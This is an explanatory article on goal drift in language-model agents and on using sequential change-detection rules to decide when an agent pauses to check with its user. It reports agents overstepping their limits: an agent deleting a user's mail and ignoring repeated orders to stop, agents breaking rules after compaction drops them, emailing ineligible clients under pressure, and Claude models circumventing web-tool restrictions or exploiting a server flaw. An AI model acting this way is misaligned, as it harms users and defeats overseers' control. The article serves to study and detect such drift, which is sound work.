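# When an AI agent should stop and check its goal: drift signals, alarm thresholds and clarifying questions

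## What it means for an agent's working goal to drift

A language-model agent uses a large language model to work through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search or a database query. On a long task, the agent can start working toward something other than what its user wants, which researchers call goal drift. The agent can guard against this by stopping to ask the user, but needless questions take up the user's attention, and late ones leave wasted work or irreversible damage. Sequential detection theory, a branch of statistics, studies a similar problem, which is how to detect a change in a stream of data quickly with few false alarms. How much it can help agents depends on what exactly changes when a goal drifts.

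### Agents, context and compaction

The word "agent" had no settled meaning in computing until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopted a short definition after gathering 211 proposals from readers: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only writes text. When it requests an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. One turn of this loop is a step. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. Runs are getting longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

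At each step, the model has only its training and its context to go on. The context consists of the user's instruction, the agent's earlier requests, the results that came back, and any files it has opened. An instruction given at step 1 can therefore influence step 150 only if it is still in the context and the model still gives it weight. Neither is certain, because the context has a maximum size, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how a model's recall of its context weakens as the context fills up, well before it reaches that maximum.

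The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software has the model summarise the context as it nears its limit, then starts a fresh context from the summary. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but omits redundant tool results, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance shows only later. A limit on what the agent may do can easily be such a detail, because it doesn't affect the work until the agent is about to overstep it.

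Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, described a case of this in February 2026. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Willison quotes her as saying that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". It then began deleting her old mail and continued despite repeated orders to stop. The AI Incident Database also records the episode as *Incident 1542*. Yue's explanation covers only part of what happened, because the loss of the original instruction does not explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

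### The intended goal and the working goal

The intended goal is what the user wants done now, including anything the request leaves unsaid and any limits on how the agent may do it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from background standards the user may not think to mention. For example, someone who asks for a bug fix wants the whole program to work and to stay in the same programming language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the agent and user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. An agent that delivers exactly what the user asked for still violates the intended goal if it uses a method the user had ruled out.

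An agent's working goal is the goal its current actions actually serve, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* because a model's statements about its own goals may not be faithful. They make no claim about what goes on inside the model. An agent can therefore restate the correct goal at every step and still have drifted.

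For example, a finance manager asks an agent for a report on the company's third quarter, with revenue and costs for each region and a line or two on every large change since the second quarter. The agent may read the company's ledger but must not write to it. The run takes 200 steps. At step 100 the software compacts the context into a summary that lists the finished tables but omits the rule about the ledger. At step 115 the agent notices that one region's revenue differs slightly between the ledger and the sales database. It spends five steps checking and finds that the difference is too small to affect any figure in the report, so a footnote would be enough. But from step 120 it traces individual invoices, and from step 150 it posts corrections to the ledger. Its actions now serve the goal of making the two databases agree.

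Goal drift is a difference between the working goal and the intended goal that develops during a run. In the example, it begins at step 120. The agent lost an instruction at step 100, but that loss alone was not drift, because the agent's actions, including the checks at steps 115 to 119, still served the report for another twenty steps and might have done so to the end.

Published definitions of drift differ mainly in what they measure the agent against. Arike and colleagues define drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal given in the instructions, as when a coding agent with permission to change certain files gradually moves into forbidden directories. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares behaviour with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context. This comparison suits experiments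 because the text is fixed and recorded. But a user cares about what she wants now, which the text may never have captured or may no longer describe.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal, through actions that may each look reasonable. In its example, a search agent finds the actress it needs with its first query, then makes three more queries about the same film. The report agent fails in the same way, and the failure is hard to catch partly because a query at step 121 is not odd in itself.

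*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two causes of drift. The goal may have disappeared from the later context, as the ledger rule did, or it may still be there but attached to the wrong object, as when an agent follows an instruction to explain a large change but explains it for the wrong region. Reminding the agent of its instructions could fix the first problem but may do little for the second.

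### Three histories behind a wrong goal

When an agent is working on the wrong thing, the user cannot tell from that alone why. The instruction may have been incomplete from the start, the agent may have departed from a clear instruction, or the user's wishes may have changed without the agent adjusting. These cases are very different in detection theory, which is about finding a change point, the unknown step at which the distribution of a drift signal changes. A drift signal is any number or flag, available at each step, that tends to differ before and after drift.

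An agent can have the wrong goal from the start because its instructions were incomplete. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar ones. This is not drift, because the gap exists at step 1. A detector that looks for a change would miss it, since the agent does the same kind of work throughout and every action agrees with the instruction as written. The remedy is to check the request itself for what is missing, which may be the goal, an input, a constraint or background knowledge in the classification that Gulati and colleagues use. The agent does not need to ask about every omission. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in details on their own while keeping side effects under control.

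*Departure from a clear instruction.* The ledger case is of this kind, and it is the kind that fits the theory. A suitable signal behaves differently before and after step 120, and nobody knows in advance where that boundary lies. The sharp boundary is an idealisation. An agent may chase one stray invoice, return to the report, then chase ten, and two careful readers of the log could disagree about when the drift began. Arike and colleagues point out that goals can shift gradually, with only subtle changes in behaviour.

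If the user's intended goal changes during a run and the agent's working goal doesn't, the resulting gap counts as drift. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes additions to a request, revisions of it and retractions of some part. Suppose the manager writes at step 80 that she now needs only the two largest regions, and the agent carries on with all of them. Her message records the change and when it happened, so the only thing left to check is whether the agent complied. If she changes her mind and tells nobody, no signal computed from the run will show it, and only a check-in scheduled in advance could reveal it.

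The distinction between changed wishes and incomplete instructions is not sharp. Under Zou and colleagues' definitions, an addition may supply something the user left out at first, and a revision may correct her own mistake, so what she wanted may have been the same all along. This hardly matters for the agent, because in either case a message at a known step changes the request.

### Needless questions and late ones

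Sequential detection therefore applies mainly to departures from a clear instruction, where the agent can make two errors. The first is a false alarm, a pause to check intent when no drift has occurred. For example, the agent stops at step 40 to ask whether the manager still wants figures by region, and she says yes. This interrupts her, and OpenAI notes that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The second error is detecting drift late. If drift begins at step 120 and the agent first asks at step 180, the detection delay, counted from the onset of drift to the alarm, is 60 steps. That work is lost, and someone has to find and reverse thirty steps' worth of corrections to the ledger.

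The agent cannot avoid both errors, because it cannot tell from a single step whether its goal has drifted. Healthy work sometimes looks like a detour, for example when a region's accounts turn out to be in an unfamiliar format, and drifted work often looks like part of the job. Suppose an automatic check flags 10% of healthy steps and 40% of drifted ones (these figures are invented), each step independently of the others. The agent could ask at the first flag, or wait for two or three flags in a row. If *p* is the chance of a flag at any one step, the mean wait for *k* flags in a row is (1 − *p*^*k*) / (*p*^*k*(1 − *p*)) steps, which gives the following:

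| The agent asks after | Mean steps to a needless question in a healthy run | Mean steps to a question once drift begins | Chance that it alters the ledger before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 10 | 2.5 | practically nil |
| 2 flags in a row | 110 | 9 | 2% |
| 3 flags in a row | 1,110 | 24 | 28% |

An agent that asks at every flag would interrupt the manager about twelve times before step 120. If it waits for three flags, it asks her no needless questions before that step in nine out of ten runs, but in more than a quarter of runs it has started writing to the ledger by the time it asks. Waiting for extra evidence screens out chance flags in healthy work, but it also delays the question once the work has gone wrong.

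The trade-off holds for a given signal, but a better signal can both raise fewer false alarms and catch drift sooner. If the check flagged 5% of healthy steps and 60% of drifted ones, the three-flag rule would raise a needless question about once in 8,400 steps and catch drift in about nine steps. Real signals are likely to do worse, because this arithmetic assumes that flags are independent. In practice, one awkward file may produce several flags in a row, which would make false alarms arrive sooner.

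The central question is how much evidence of drift should justify interrupting the user. Answering it requires a signal that behaves differently after drift and a rule for accumulating evidence over many steps. CUSUM, a standard rule in detection theory, keeps a running sum, which is better than counting consecutive flags because a single unflagged step resets that count. The alarm threshold should depend on the stakes. A manager whose ledger is exposed should accept more false alarms than one whose agent can only edit a draft. The agent also needs a question that will expose the drift. At step 126, the user might answer yes to "Shall I continue?" without thinking, whereas asking whether to correct a small mismatch or put it in a footnote would end the detour. Detection theory helps most with the rule and the threshold, but even there, the quality of the signal and the harm from false alarms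 and missed drift have to be determined separately.

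## How and how often agents' goals drift

How quickly a detector can catch drift depends on how the drift develops. A sudden, lasting change shows clearly in a drift signal, but a slow one gives little evidence early on, and an agent may drift and recover before anyone notices. Researchers have produced drift in experiments, mostly by deliberately putting agents under pressure. It is much less clear how often drift occurs in ordinary work.

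### Drift by action and by inaction

Arike and colleagues made the earliest systematic measurements, testing four models from 2024 in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a fictional firm's portfolio, and its system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, so money spent on one goal could not serve the other.

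In one setting, the agent spent 30 quarters receiving messages that favoured the opposite goal, but none told it to change its goal. Stakeholders complained by email, and news articles described competitors' success. Once the agent gave in, more articles praised its new strategy.

To score drift by action, the researchers measured the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks. They then subtracted the share in the run under pressure from the share in an undisturbed baseline run. If the baseline share is 80% and the share under pressure is 60%, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and negative results count as 0. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More capable models did not always drift less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored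 above 0.9 on the profit goal. Adding a few sentences to tell the agent that the stated goal was its only goal removed nearly all of the drift.

Those sentences were not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits temporarily, for example until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the less completely most agents switched to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with phases of 64 steps.

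In this setting the researchers also scored drift by inaction, meaning failure to sell what the agent had bought during the temporary phase. The score is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the share in the baseline run. It was consistently higher than the score for drift by action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but kept more of the old ones the longer the temporary phase had lasted. A detector that examines one action at a time would miss this, because each purchase is correct and only the portfolio is wrong. The agent in the finance example could drift in the same way if it returned to its report but left its unauthorised corrections in the ledger.

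Arike and colleagues also tested whether distance alone between the instruction and the current step causes drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the risk of drift depends more on what the agent has been doing than on how many steps it has taken.

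### Drift inherited from an earlier run

Arike and colleagues' score for action covers the whole run up to the current step, which blurs the moment of change. Suppose an agent with a constant budget invests correctly for 20 quarters and then puts all its new money into the wrong stocks. At quarter 25 its score would still be only 0.2, if the baseline agent always invests correctly. *Inherited Goal Drift* therefore measures the state at each step:

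drift at step *t* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*

Here *A* is the amount in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the amount in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal, 1 when it all serves the opposite one, and 0.5 when the agent invests nothing. It can return to 0 if drift reverses. The researchers carried the previous score forward in quarters without any investment, so a series of high scores may be weaker evidence than it appears.

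The researchers used this score to repeat the experiment on newer models, with ten random variations of the simulation and a strongly worded prompt. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and continued it for ten more. In a separate test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions.

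| Model | After taking over a drifted run | After its own goal is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but struggles to pursue it | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but struggles to pursue it | Adopts the new goal |
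| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept its old goal after the reversal. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model overall and the only one that consistently returned to zero drift when it took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-step temporary goal. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money on it, but did not sell the old holdings.

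Inherited drift begins before the new agent's first step, so a detector that learns what is normal from that agent's early behaviour would treat the drift as normal. To catch it, a detector has to compare the agent's work with the original instruction, or with the part of the run that came before the drift.

The results depend heavily on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered a hospital emergency queue with instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. Drift was the proportion of patient pairs in the wrong order. Every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over a drifted run under pressure. But scores fluctuated more than in the stock market simulation, even for models that held to the goal, which makes drift of the same size harder to detect. The researchers suggest that the models' own preferences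 may have influenced the results, since the goal they had to resist was treating people according to need.

### Gradual averages and sudden switches

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this effect of preferences directly. A coding agent handled 12 requests in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators. The researchers tested three models on three pairs of values, with ten runs for each combination, and used automatic pattern matching to check whether the new code followed the rule.

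GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy, and rarely away from them. When the rule was to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini's violation rate climbed from zero to 100% by the ninth request. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest drift, by contrast, was away from privacy. Some violations also occurred without hostile comments, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm a rising trend in those cases. These violations may have been mistakes, which a detector could easily confuse with drift.

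Saebo and colleagues conclude that drift can emerge gradually, but their curves are averages over ten runs, and an average can rise gradually even if no single run does. If one run starts violating the rule at the second request, another at the fourth and a third at the ninth, and each violates it every time afterwards, the average rises step by step. An abrupt, lasting switch is quicker to detect than gradual drift because every step after it adds evidence at the full rate, which is the case CUSUM handles best. If a run instead becomes slightly more likely to break the rule with each request, the first steps after drift begins look almost healthy.

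Some evidence suggests that agents switch goals abruptly. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, an agent whose goal was reversed almost always followed one goal or the other completely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes similar behaviour in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. These collapses show no clear link to the context filling up. They are also a broader failure than goal drift, since an agent stuck in a loop may not be serving any goal. Shen and colleagues, however, describe goal drift as emerging gradually. Both patterns probably occur, and finding out which is more common would require plots of individual runs.

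### Limits that disappear from the context

An agent can retain its task but lose the limits on how it may do it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models released or previewed by 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents did routine work, such as sorting a mailbox or recovering a failed service, in simulations that always had a permitted way to finish. The researchers varied whether a summary had removed the limits from the agent's context and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. They counted a forbidden action as a violation only if it took effect in the simulation. Each cell below covers 300 runs.

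| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

Time pressure and similar demands mattered less, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% among runs where the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available. In ten further kinds of task that combined all three conditions, 62% of runs ended in a violation, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated these runs with the limits restored, none of the 250 ended in a violation.

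A further test checked whether compaction itself caused the violations. On four of these tasks, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary left those limits out, but never when they had the full context or a summary that kept the limits. In one task, the summary kept the aim of restoring a failed service and mentioned that an earlier version was available, but dropped the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. In all 25 runs, the agent went ahead without approval.

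The researchers removed the limits on purpose and chose tasks with high violation rates, so the 87% does not measure how often real summaries omit limits or how often compaction causes harm. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction reduced agents' compliance with soft organisational policies 8.3 times as much as their compliance with hard safety norms. This is plausible, since a model may have learned general safety norms in training, whereas a company's rule about its ledger exists only in the context.

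Compaction also damages other parts of an agent's work. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, interrupted each one partway, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. It still had the original instruction, but was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed. On average it solved 56.7% of the tasks, and with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it solved 68.5%. Some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled conclusions, and the agent stopped too early. Others left out progress, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. An agent can fail in these ways without its goal changing. But a drift signal might flag repeated work, so compaction could cause false alarms as well as drift.

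When compaction drops a limit from an agent's context, the agent's behaviour may stay healthy until a forbidden action becomes possible. A single action, such as deleting a backup, may then do all the harm, so a detector that waits for evidence to build up over several steps would be too late. But compaction happens at a known point, so the software can compare the summary with the original limits then, without any statistics.

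### Widening the search before acting

In other cases, drift comes with some warning. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small asset management firm in Hong Kong whose agent had to email a quarterly update to eligible clients. Recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing. In the main condition, only 14 of the 415 contacts in the database were eligible. A manager sent messages complaining that there were too few recipients, but never told the agent to relax an eligibility requirement. If the agent asked for clarification, it received a stock reply, such as an instruction to use its judgement, so asking could not settle the matter.

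Voroshilov measured query drift, which means searching for people outside the permitted group, and action drift, which means contacting them. With the conditions stated in the system prompt, all fifteen pressured runs included at least one query that dropped a condition. The agent contacted people outside the group in two of the fifteen runs after three messages from the manager, and in four of fifteen after six. Without pressure, none of ten runs showed either kind of drift.

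A wider query could therefore serve as an early warning, while the agent can still discard the results without emailing anyone. But it is a poor predictor of harm. In the three-message condition, thirteen of fifteen agents looked at the wider list and did not use it. Their queries may not count as goal drift, since an agent might search widely to find out how many people the conditions exclude. An alarm at the first wide query would have interrupted the manager in every pressured run, but waiting for the first improper email would have been too late to protect its recipient.

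The prompt made a larger difference than the number of messages. When the agent was told only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it contacted ineligible people in thirteen of fifteen runs, and in one of those it reached 220 recipients. Much of this resulted from the incomplete instruction rather than drift. The data also affected which condition the agent dropped. When ignoring consent would add the most contacts, it ignored consent in all fifteen runs. Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, not an estimate of prevalence, which seems right for one fictional firm and one task, tested almost entirely on one model.

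### Outdated wishes and misapplied goals

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test that measures drift after a user's wishes change. The test turns automatically graded tasks, such as programming and maths problems, into dialogues in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. It includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

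On 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more replaced and withdrawn information. The researchers then gave eight recent models a set of 125 tasks. The models completely solved 58% to 64% of them when the final request came in a single message, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest dialogues. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%.

The harder dialogues also averaged 37 turns, compared with 13 for the easy ones, so the researchers ran a control in which they gave the full request in the first turn and filled the remaining turns with confirmations that nothing had changed. The mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while dialogues of the same length with real changes scored 0.469. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. Outdated requirements explain some of it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer need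 not come from any particular outdated requirement. Even when they gave the model a correct list of current requirements, which their remedy StateForge tries to do automatically, its score stayed below the single-message score.

Most of these tasks end in one answer, so a detector would have no series of actions in which to watch drift develop. In another test, the agent used tools, for instance to arrange deliveries. When the user's request changed along the way, the partial-credit score was 0.103 lower than with a direct request, but the gap did not show when the user restated the final request at the end. Restating the request this way may prevent more errors than a detector would.

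Arjmandi attributes drift to two causes. In commitment drift, the agent loses its goal, and in binding drift, it misapplies the goal. To separate them, he built an agent that plays puzzle games. Ordinary code stores the agent's plan, and another mechanism keeps each goal linked to its object. When he removed the stored plan, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while its rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at 0.00.

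The jump is less informative than it looks, because an agent that cannot see a plan will seldom follow it. The experiment also never produced binding drift. Wrong-object errors stayed at zero even without the linking mechanism, because code determined which object each action affected. The main result comes from one game, only two of the three runs without a stored plan produced a usable score, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction between commitment drift and binding drift is still useful for choosing a signal. After commitment drift the agent takes different types of action, while after binding drift it takes the right type of action on the wrong object, which a signal based only on action type would miss. Arjmandi also found a bug that credited 96 actions in one run to the wrong object, which made a healthy agent appear to drift.

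### Incidents in practice and the missing base rate

Outside these experiments, the best evidence comes from developers' reports of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real systems: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on the web tool. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

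As in the compaction experiments, the agent kept to its task and broke a limit, but here the trigger seems to have been an obstacle, such as a blocked page. That would make drift easier to detect, because a refused request usually appears in the log and marks a moment when drift is more likely. Anthropic also thinks clearer descriptions of the permitted actions might have prevented some of the cases, so not all of them were departures from a clear instruction.

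The few published rates of goal drift vary widely with the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), but these were hacking exercises in which it had internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off.

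At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that had them, and the search found only the four serious incidents that the company already knew about. It could not have counted milder drift, such as a detour into invoices. Anthropic adds that in all four incidents the models kept to the exercise they had been set, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. It considers similar misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where users don't ask for cyberattacks.

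*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the closest figure to a per-step drift rate. It reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its completions (individual outputs). If each step is one completion and the risk is the same at every step, fewer than 2% of 200-step runs would include a circumvention. This estimate covers only one form of drift, and only the cases that monitoring caught.

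A single rate could also mislead, because the risk is probably not constant. The experiments suggest it rises after a compaction that drops a limit, after a long stretch of work on another goal, and when someone keeps pressing for a different result. The studies also count different things as a step, which was a trading quarter for Arike and colleagues and a coding request for Saebo and colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that no single step count defines a long task. In its example, a run had 98 actions, but only the two that changed something outside the agent mattered. It also notes that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80, so a struggling agent would add many steps to the total and make drift per step look rarer.

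Even with an agreed unit, someone would have to decide which runs had drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem. A useful base rate would require a large sample of ordinary runs in which reviewers had marked whether drift occurred and when it began. No published study of current models provides such a base rate, so nobody can say how many alarms would be real. For example, if drift began once in every 10,000 steps, the three-flag rule in the finance example, with a false alarm about every 1,110 steps, would lead the agent to ask roughly nine needless questions for each real case of drift.

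## How sequential detection trades false alarms against delay

When statisticians don't know the base rate of changes, they usually fix the rate of false alarms. They allow, for example, one false alarm per 1,000 healthy steps, then look for the rule that detects a real change soonest. They have almost completely solved this problem for abrupt, lasting changes in a signal whose behaviour before and after the change is known. Agents' runs only partly meet those conditions, but the solution shows how the rule, the threshold and the quality of the signal each affect the delay.

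### The evidence in a single step

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard problem. A stream of observations follows one probability distribution up to an unknown change point and a different one from then on. In the simplest version, the statistician knows both distributions, and each observation is independent of the others. After each observation, a detection rule either raises an alarm or waits for more data, based only on the observations so far.

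For an agent, the observation could be the verdict of a judge, a second language model that checks after every step whether the agent's work still serves the stated goal. Suppose the judge flags 5.2% of healthy steps and 54.8% of drifted ones, each independently of the others. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured these rates for a real judge, but across several kinds of failure, not just goal drift.

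A flag is then about 10.5 times as likely on a drifted step as on a healthy one (0.548/0.052). The natural logarithm of this ratio, 2.36, is the log-likelihood ratio of a flag. For an unflagged step it is ln(0.452/0.948), or −0.74. The likelihood ratios of independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and a running total measures the evidence from all steps so far.

In healthy work the total falls by 0.58 per step on average, because 0.052 × 2.36 − 0.948 × 0.74 = −0.58. In drifted work it rises by 0.96 per step, because 0.548 × 2.36 − 0.452 × 0.74 = 0.96. The signs do not depend on these particular rates. For any signal that drift affects, the average is negative before the change and positive after it, because data on average fit the distribution that produced them better than they fit any other. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

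*D* = Σ *f*₁(*x*) ln(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

Here *f*₀(*x*) and *f*₁(*x*) are the probabilities of observation *x* in healthy and drifted work, and the sum is over all possible observations. When steps are independent, *D* is the signal's information rate, meaning the evidence of drift it supplies per step. If the judge flagged healthy and drifted steps equally often, *D* would be zero and no rule could detect drift from the flags.

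### Four rules for raising an alarm

The oldest rule, the Shewhart chart, comes from factory quality control. It uses only the current observation and raises an alarm if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. With a yes-or-no judge, this means raising an alarm at the first flag, which gives a false alarm about every 19 healthy steps and detects drift after about 2 steps. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because every flag has the same ratio, 2.36, and a threshold above that would never produce an alarm. But at a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the highest chance of raising an alarm at the very step when the change occurs, which is what matters if a single action could delete a backup.

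CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, also uses the earlier observations. It keeps a sum *W* that starts at zero and changes at each step by the log-likelihood ratio *ℓ*, but never falls below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

The test raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Without the reset to zero, 119 healthy steps would lower the total to about −69, and the agent would have to drift for more than 70 steps before the total returned to zero. With the reset, *W* equals the evidence for drift counted from whichever past step makes drift look most likely. When an alarm sounds, the last step at which *W* was zero is therefore an estimate of when the drift began, and the agent can check the work it has done since then.

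In the earlier finance example, the agent drifts at step 120. Suppose the judge misses that step, flags steps 121 and 122, misses 123, and flags 124 and 125. If *W* is zero after step 120, it goes to 2.36, 4.71, 3.97, 6.33 and 8.68 over the next five steps, so a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 alarms at step 125. A rule that requires three flags in a row would not have alarmed by then.

Shiryaev's rule, from the early 1960s, works out the probability that drift has already begun and alarms when that probability passes a chosen level. It needs a prior, usually a constant probability *ρ* that drift begins at any given step. If *π* is the current probability of drift, the rule first allows for the chance that drift has just begun and then applies Bayes' theorem to the new observation, whose likelihood ratio is *Λ*:

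*π*′ = *π* + (1 − *π*)*ρ*

new *π* = *π*′*Λ* / (*π*′*Λ* + 1 − *π*′)

Suppose that drift begins once in every 10,000 steps and that the judge has flagged nothing for a while. One flag raises the probability of drift to 0.2%, a second in a row raises it to 2%, a third to 19% and a fourth to 71%. An alarm after three consecutive flags would therefore still probably be false. If the prior is right and the alarm level exactly meets the permitted probability of a false alarm, no other rule within that limit has a shorter average delay. For agents, however, nobody has measured the base rate *ρ*.

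The Shiryaev–Roberts rule removes the need for *ρ* by letting it shrink towards zero. What remains is a statistic *R*, which starts at zero and follows

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *Λ*ₙ

After a quiet stretch, one, two and three consecutive flags take *R* to about 20, 220 and 2,360. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps between false alarms. This is because the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 in healthy work (here 0.052 × 10.5 + 0.948 × 0.48), so *R* grows by 1 per step on average. The average value of *R* at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of steps taken, and *R* must have reached 1,000 by then. CUSUM has the same guarantee if its threshold is ln(1,000), or 6.9. *R* adds up the evidence for every possible change point, while CUSUM uses only the largest term, so CUSUM can never alarm first.

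*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) gives a reason to prefer Shiryaev–Roberts when real changes are rare. If the detector restarts after every false alarm and the real change comes after many of them, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest possible average delay for a given rate of false alarms. An agent that drifts once in 10,000 steps and asks a needless question every 1,000 would roughly meet these conditions, provided that each reassuring answer restarts the detector.

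All of these rules use an observation at every step, which takes a lot of compute if each one is a call to a second model. Xie and colleagues describe versions that skip some observations based on the data so far. For normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm levels, one such version of Shiryaev's rule cut the number of observations by more than half while keeping the delay within 10% of the original.

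### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm when drift never occurs. For independent observations, the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so we can use the average to estimate the chance of a false alarm in a run of any length. With an average run length of 1,000, a 200-step run without drift has about an 18% chance of at least one needless question.

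A false-alarm rate per step is easy to confuse with a rate per run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies change detection to text from a language model, to find the token (word fragment) at which the model starts making things up. A typical text in its data has about 120 tokens, and each one could trigger a false alarm. Allowing a false alarm in 1% of texts therefore means allowing one in roughly 10,000 tokens, not one in 100.

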